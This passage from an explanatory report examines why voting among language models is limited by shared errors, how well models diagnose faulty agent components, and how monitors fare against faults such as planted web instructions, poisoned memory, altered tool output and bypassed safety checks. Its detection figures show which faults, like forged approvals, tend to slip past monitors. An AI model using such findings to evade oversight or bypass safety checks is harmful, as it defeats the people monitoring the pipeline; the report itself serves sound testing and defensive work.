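Voting helps only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. A majority of three researchers, each right 95% of the time, reaches about 99% only if their errors are independent. If 3% of brochures are confusing enough to mislead every copy, the majority is right only about 97% of the time, at three times the price of a single copy, and adding more copies can't raise accuracy above 97%.

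*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this ceiling applies to any method that selects one of the models' answers, including votes and debates. All 67 models tested, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 17, which would look like a shared error.

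The number of truly separate opinions on a panel can be surprisingly small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates it with a standard formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

A panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, three judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and an unlimited number to less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for simulated judges with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between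 the panel and the simulated judges.

Agents built on the same model are likely to share more errors than agents built on different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Llama vision model and a closely related language-only model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, so upgrading every agent in a panel may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

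Using models from different companies helps only a little. In Chen's main comparison, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

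Most of these results come from questions with fixed answers, and errors in open-ended research may overlap less. The results still suggest that the council would gain more from three researchers using different sources than from three models reading the same brochure.

### Naming the faulty component

A vote can overrule a bad agent without identifying it, but a developer has to know which agent is bad to repair or replace it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* tests whether a model can read the record of one run and name the likely fault and the component responsible. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, contains 275 records of runs by five agent systems, with 25 records for each of ten fault types and 25 with no fault.

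DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the five models tested, identified the right fault type in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component 31% of the time, and both 22% of the time. The benchmark doesn't yet score whether a model finds the exact step. DeepSeek-v4-pro was the only frontier model in the test, and the other four were Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters.

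Accuracy depended heavily on the fault. The table shows how often a model's first three guesses included the right answer. The last row instead shows how many fault-free runs the model recognised as fault-free.

| Fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Agent doesn't answer in time | 20 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 3 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
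| Tool output altered | 5 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Safety check bypassed | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| No fault | 24 of 25 | 22 of 25 |

The models did well when the record contained an explicit error message, and badly when a wrong result looked normal. A reader can't tell a forged approval from a safety check apart from a real one without knowing that the request should have been refused.

Showing Qwen3-14B the matching fault-free run raised its recognition of oversized responses by 55 points and of slow tools by 35. But it didn't help with bypassed safety checks, and it made altered output slightly harder to recognise. REPA's higher score of 77% was for finding an agent that had stopped answering.

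The cost of diagnosis depends mostly on how much of the record the model reads. The median full record was about 108,000 tokens long. Using DeepSeek-v4-pro to read all 275 records cost $16.45 in full and $1.91 in a version with one line per step, with similar accuracy. Both are affordable, but a pipeline that automatically replaced the component the model identified as faulty would replace the wrong one more than two thirds of the time.

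### Running the safeguard against a sound partner

A tester has to run each safeguard with a working agent as well as a faulty one, and count the good work that the safeguard delays, changes or blocks. Otherwise, a pipeline that rejects everything would look successful, because it stops every fault from spreading.

Xie and colleagues' results show how misleading a containment score can be on its own. In AutoGen, a plainly worded false claim reached the final result in at most 5% of undefended runs, so there was almost nothing to prevent. With AGrail, the claim never got through, but only 8.3% of runs produced a usable result. The lightest form of claim tracking also had a perfect containment score, and 99.2% of its runs produced a usable result. All of these runs contained a planted claim, so they don't show how often claim tracking blocks true statements when no false claim has been planted.

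*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms by testing monitors on equal numbers of sound and faulty runs of several applications. One monitor was GPT-4o acting as a judge. The other was LumiMAS's own detector, which learns an application's normal timing, token use and text from about 2,000 sound runs, then flags runs that differ.

| Fault | GPT-4o: faults caught | GPT-4o: sound runs flagged | Trained detector: faults caught | Trained detector: sound runs flagged |
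|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in a web page | 97% | 87% | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 90% | 49% | 84% | 24% |
| Hallucination | 21% | 6% | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answer | 93% | 11% | 65% | 33% |
| Poisoned memory | 89% | 30% | 61% | 65% |

On planted web instructions, the judge did very well on faulty runs but poorly on sound ones. The trained detector did far better on this test, but on poisoned memory it flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones. The detector averaged 0.057 seconds per run, while the judge took 5 to 18 seconds. The detector may need retraining when the application changes, and the underlying models are now old.

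Testing on equal numbers of sound and faulty runs also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. On average, the trained detector caught 77% of faults and flagged 27% of sound runs. If 20 of every 1,000 bus reports contained a fault, it would catch about 15 of them and raise about 260 false alarms, so only one alarm in 18 would be real. Solomon and colleagues added a second agent that reviews each alarm, which cut false alarms by about 60%. Even if this agent never dismissed a real fault, seven out of eight remaining alarms would be false.

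A full test pairs the agents with a sound partner and a faulty one, each with and without the safeguard. Huang and colleagues' table reports all four combinations. If its figures are taken at face value, using the Challenger alone lowered the score by 1.6 points with a sound coder and raised it by 27.4 with a faulty, rewritten one. It would therefore raise the average score if more than about 5.5% of jobs had such a fault.

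Some of the runs with a sound partner should include a finding that is surprising but true, such as a new brochure that corrects the range in the old one. If the researcher reports only what everyone expects, a safeguard that objects to anything unusual will pass the test.
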